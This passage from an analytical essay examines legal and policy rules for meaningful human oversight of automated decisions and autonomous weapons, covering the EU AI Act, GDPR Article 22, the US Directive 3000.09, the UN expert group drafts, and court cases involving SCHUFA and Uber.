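These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Herbert's company could therefore buy a biased system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The regulation also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so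 organisations now need only take measures that support such understanding.

### When does a signature count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

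If a human takes part in the decision, Article 22 may not apply, which gives organisations an incentive to try to avoid it by adding a signature. Europe's data protection regulators anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Oversight has to be meaningful and not a "token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2025 the UK Parliament amended its own version of the rule so that a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

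How often a reviewer disagrees with the software is a poor test of whether her involvement is real. Ruth overrules about five of her 120 recommendations a day. The software is right 95 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reviewer would overrule only six. Ruth's low rate therefore doesn't show that she is a rubber stamp, but it doesn't show that she reviews cases properly either, because a colleague who rejected five at random would have the same rate. A regulator would have to look at which cases she changed, what evidence she saw and what happened when she disagreed.

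The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. However, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

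The Court of Justice was worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe them one because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The bank is like Herbert when he can only pass on a verdict. The ruling places the duty to explain on the organisation that understands the score. This helps to close an accountability gap, but it does not identify a person who is to blame.

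### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, uses Aegis, a naval defence system that can engage more than 100 targets at once, to illustrate how flexible such judgement can be. A ship's commander chooses in advance how much autonomy to give the system against each type of threat. She may require human approval for one type and let the system deal with another by itself.

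Some of the directive's requirements come close to the tracking condition. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else break off or obtain further instructions. This makes it follow the commander's plans, but those plans may not reflect the morally relevant reasons. Other requirements help with tracing. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

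Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them. An investigator would therefore know who had approved a weapon. But those officials could not know what a commander would face in a particular operation, and the commander might know little about their tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

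### The wording in Geneva

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and later set up a group of experts to draft possible rules. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026 that prohibition was no longer explicit. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text required such control without making clear that weapons lacking it were forbidden.

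Human Rights Watch also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". That requirement had been the draft's closest match to tracing, because it linked knowledge of the weapon's effects to the people who would have to answer for an attack. The draft that the ICRC (2026) commented on in August again required predictability and explainability. It also banned using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, which supports tracking.

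The group's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. People can't always tell in advance which combination will count as the weapon system, and deciding in advance which person has to understand it would be equally hard.

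In the last week of talks, delegates were still discussing where to put the word "human". The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control (United Nations transcript).

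On 21 November 2026, a conference of the treaty's member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The agreement does not commit anyone to binding rules, and because members decide by consensus, any one of them can block a text. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

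The table compares what each set of rules requires of the human. The GDPR row includes the regulators' guidelines, and the UN row draws on the 2025 and 2026 drafts, which are not binding.

| Rules | Presence | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must oversee the system, but not each decision | Its capacities and limits | To override and stop it | Not stated, except as "support" | An assigned overseer, with no stated duty to answer for results |
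| GDPR, Article 22 | In the decision itself, or on request | Competence and all relevant data | To change the decision | Not stated | The organisation |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not for each attack | Training and clear controls | To switch functions on and off | Limits on the attack, no minimum for thought | Officials who approve the weapon, commanders and operators |
| UN drafts | Depends on context | Predictable and explainable effects | A human chain of command | Depends on context | Humans, but no particular one |

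None of these rules sets a minimum time for human review. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target, or a caseworker who spends four minutes on a claim, may therefore have all the training and authority a rule requires but too little time to do the job.

### One phrase, different controllers

Turkey and the campaigners could accept much of the same text because they understood "control" differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the UN chair had raised this difficulty when he asked states whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect, with people exercising it before a weapon selects its target.

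The philosopher Scott Robbins shows that the phrase "meaningful human control" can mean many different things. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be suitably qualified, or the control, which must be more than a formality. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or someone the system affects. People may control a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs or where it may be used. "Human" may also describe a style of control, so that a machine could exercise human control if it responded to reasons as people do. Robbins reads the tracking condition this way, since a system could meet it with no person involved in a particular decision. That reading is possible for tracking alone, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, which needs a person. The ambiguity also gives Human Rights Watch a good reason to care whether "human" applies to control as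 well as judgement. If only the judgement has to be human, a state might argue that a machine can supply the control.

One of Robbins's examples is the architect Eyal Weizman, who lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. An official said he did not know why the algorithm had flagged Weizman, and that Weizman would have to supply 15 years of travel history to help find out.

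Imagine two border agencies that want to prevent such cases. In the first, an experienced officer reviews every flag and can cancel any of them, but the software gives her no reasons. The second has no reviewing officer, but its designers have removed unreliable data, a parliamentary committee has approved the factors the software may use, and travellers can see and correct their files before they book. Both agencies announce that their software is under meaningful human control, but the first means that an operator controls the outputs, while the second means that designers, legislators and travellers control the inputs.

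Weizman might do better with the second agency, because he could find the mistake himself. But if the agencies were in the EU, the second agency's decisions would count as solely automated under Article 22, while the first agency's might not if its officer reviewed them well enough. A useful announcement would therefore have to specify who controls what, and when.

### What is the control for?

Davidovic thinks people often demand human control without deciding what they want it to achieve. She distinguishes five purposes, each of which calls for a different design:

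1. Safety and precision. The human belongs wherever tests show that she prevents mistakes, and if she causes more than she prevents, she should not be there.
2. Responsibility and accountability. Somebody must be responsible, and even a fairly arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. Accountability may only require an explanation of the decision.
3. Morality and dignity. If it is degrading to die by a machine's decision, a human has to make the final decision to kill.
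4. Democratic engagement and consent. The people whom a system affects need to understand it well enough to accept it or challenge it.
5. Institutional stability. The appearance of control may help people trust an institution, even if the human makes no practical difference.

Suppose an army appoints one officer to answer for every attack by an autonomous weapon. It trains him thoroughly, tells him what the weapon can and cannot do, and has him accept the role in writing. He can forbid the weapon's use, but he takes no part in individual attacks. If he lets a commander use it recklessly, a court can convict him, so the arrangement serves the purpose of responsibility. Fear of prison might make him more cautious, but the weapon is no better at recognising a soldier who is surrendering. And if dignity requires a human to decide that a particular soldier should die, the arrangement does not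 meet that requirement, because no human makes that decision.

The purposes can also conflict in the other direction. The hospital director's pumps made patients safer but could leave nobody to blame for a death. If an army made a missile defence wait for a slower, more error-prone human, sailors might die for the sake of dignity or responsibility. Davidovic doubts that either would justify this. She sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining several on equally good evidence, so she would put the human wherever the results are best.

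She also explains how testing can weaken human control. Suppose software tells naval officers how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. During trials, the officers keep distrusting its correct answers when something nearby looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove that detail from the screen, and the officers begin to agree with the software. Together, the officers and software make fewer mistakes, so the system passes its tests. But the developers improved the score by making it easier for the officers to agree. If a real school bus appears later, the officers may no longer see the detail that would have made them hesitate.

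A designer could sometimes avoid this by adding information instead of removing it, such as a clearer picture showing that the object is a lorry. Both changes might raise the accuracy score by the same amount, but only the clearer picture would help an officer notice the software's next mistake. A rule that measures oversight by accuracy alone would rate both changes equally.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

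Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some emphasised that officials could overrule the software, and some required the human contribution to be meaningful. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise software that governments should perhaps not use at all.

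A rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed program easier to adopt and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person checking it. Suppose tests show that a program for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accuses one claimant in ten. An agency would normally find it hard to defend using this program, but under the rule it can promise that a caseworker will check every accusation. The caseworkers then miss many of the program's mistakes. When a newspaper reports a false accusation, the agency names the caseworker who approved it, and that caseworker becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the program's error.

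Even good instructions can add to this problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. An instruction to "check all outputs carefully" is easy for a provider to write, but a caseworker with 120 cases a day will not manage to follow it, and her failure to comply will be on record.

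Green's claim about human ability is too general, since experts doing familiar work sometimes catch errors well. But his criticism holds as long as an agency can claim the benefit of human oversight without showing that its own staff catch errors. He would require agencies to justify using the software, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it. The AI Act allows for such evidence by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee a system, although Article 14 does not specify how many errors they must catch.

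### What courts can do with a duty

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a legal duty gives an injured person grounds to sue. Without Article 22, a company could admit that its reviewers approved everything and still break no rule about automated decisions. The duty made a difference in at least one decided case.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, arguing that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that members of its risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a district court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of most of the drivers, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown, for instance, that its reviewers had spoken to the drivers or what qualifications the reviewers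 had. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how the company had reached its decisions.

This judgment answers part of Green's criticism. The court did not accept that a review was genuine just because one had taken place, and it held Uber accountable rather than the employees who had approved the closures. Uber's failure to produce evidence counted against it. Any organisation that relies on human reviewers now has a reason to record what they saw and how they decided.

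But the drivers won an explanation after they had lost their income, while Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before anyone is harmed. The case also depended on whether humans had really taken part, so it does not establish how good a real review must be. A court could decide that question under Article 14, but not before December 2027. For autonomous weapons, the laws of war already allow courts to try a commander for an unlawful attack, but no treaty yet gives courts a separate duty of human control to enforce.
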